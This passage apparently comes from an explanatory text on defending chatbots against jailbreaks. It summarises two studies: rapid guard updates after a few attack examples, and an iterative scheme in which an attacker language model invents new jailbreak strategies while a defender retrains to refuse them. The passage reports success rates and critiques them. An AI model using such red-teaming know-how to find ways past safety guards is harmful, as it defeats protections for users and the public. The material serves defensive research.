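Peng and colleagues tested this with six attack strategies and three chatbots, including GPT-4o. After one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts from the same strategies. It fell by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions of the strategies, which the defender had not seen. Much of the reduction came from the generated variations, which lowered the average success rate over both kinds of prompt from 12% to about 1.3%. The guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

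However, the modified strategies were fixed in advance and were not designed to defeat the updated guard. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the updates work might find ways to exploit them. They also assume that the defender can recognise a harmful reply after sending it.

Rapid updating works better against some harms than others. If an attacker needs weeks of access to do damage, a defender who responds within a day can tolerate a high error in the meantime. If one harmful answer is enough for a disaster, even a fast update comes too late, so the looser threshold $\delta_u$ also has to be close to zero.

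A defender can also look for new attack strategies instead of waiting for them. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a language model that starts with strategies from ten research papers, and the defender is a chatbot already trained to resist attacks. The two take turns. The attacker studies its failures, proposes new strategies and stores the prompts that worked. The defender then trains to refuse those prompts, and also trains on ordinary conversations.

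Each update starts from the original chatbot rather than the latest version. This limits forgetting, but each update takes more compute as the store grows. Retraining an image classifier on all known attacks has the same problem.

Wang and colleagues ran two rounds. After its first round of training, the attacker succeeded on 73% of harmful goals against the original defender, counting a goal as a success if any of eight prompts worked. The final defender reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%. The most common family of strategies made up about a quarter of the successes in the first round and less than 5% in the second, when other families replaced it.

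The 7% figure probably makes the defender look better than it is. Each round ends with the defender's update, so the figure was measured before the attacker could respond to the last one. A third round would have given the attacker that chance.
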